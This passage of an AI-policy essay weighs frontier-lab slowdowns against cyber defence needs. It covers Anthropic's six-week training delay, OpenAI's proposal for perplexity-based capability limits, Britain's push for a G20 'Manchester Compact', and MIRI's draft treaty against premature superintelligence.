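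Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is less substantial compared with how much Anthropic itself has sped up. METR estimated that the company is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still make 77% more progress in a year than at the old rate.

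The delay has moved some people from general research to security, one of the few cases in which slower frontier work has directly supplied defenders. These defenders protect Anthropic. Its customers and everyone else benefit if criminals can't steal its models, but the hundred new engineers did not go to banks or software maintainers.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by staying at the front itself. The blog also doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain a company that wants to evade them. In its reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept inside evaluators on its own, but thinks the rest of the plan has to apply to the whole industry. This is what the race model would lead one to expect. It also means that most of the slowdown depends on a law that nobody has passed.

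### OpenAI's capability limits

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), laboratories would agree on a limit and loosen it as safety methods and human abilities improve, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

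OpenAI argues that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. In the race model, a limit that binds both competitors lets them wait together. OpenAI has an interest in such standards because it has already accepted the disadvantages of a pause of its own, but the argument does not depend on its motives.

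The proposed yardstick is perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N places, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity is attractive because it falls fairly smoothly as models improve, while an ordinary benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it.

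The scores have serious drawbacks as the basis for a legal limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI accepts that they are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

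Perplexity also does not reflect improvements in the software around a model, known as its harness. In Semgrep's tests, a better harness greatly increased the number of flaws one model found, though the model's perplexity stayed the same. If only perplexity were limited, both defenders and attackers could still improve their results this way. The limit would not affect specialised fraud models, since they do not predict general text.

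Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where it should be, who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't. A laboratory that expects no penalty still has the reasons to go ahead that the race model describes.

### Public programmes and international agreements

Governments have so far funded cyber defence alongside frontier AI, not in place of it. Neither the American programme to set up a clearing house for vulnerabilities nor DARPA's patching contest required any laboratory to train less. This is reasonable when cyber defence is short of maintainers and data, because governments can pay for those without settling the argument about superintelligence.

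The need for defence may be growing. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the country saw more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The figure comes from reports to the National Cyber Security Centre, and Burnham gave no breakdown, so some of the rise could reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. If most of the rise is real, the reassuring figures from the first half of 2026 are out of date, and v in the allocation rule has gone up.

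Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and benefits for the public. These would govern how companies develop AI, but none commits money to fraud prevention or software repair.

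Britain has put this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids burdening British companies alone, but it delays domestic rules until other governments agree. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China to take part. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report based on Politico's, said in early December that the American government resists international regulation and that few people know what form the agreement will take. One senior figure suggested starting with a coalition of willing countries. Such a coalition could share standards and fund defence, but without the two countries that lead AI development it could do little to slow ASI.

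Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a stricter plan in November 2025, a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of ASI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research towards ASI, while letting people keep using current AI. The researchers admit that the political will does not yet exist, and that better training methods could weaken limits based on computing power.

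Under such a treaty, banks could still train payment models, which are small enough to stay under a cap designed for frontier systems. Companies that build security applications on general models could keep using today's models but would miss the improvements they might have expected from the next ones. Attackers who relied on new models would also lose access to them, if inspectors could find the chips.
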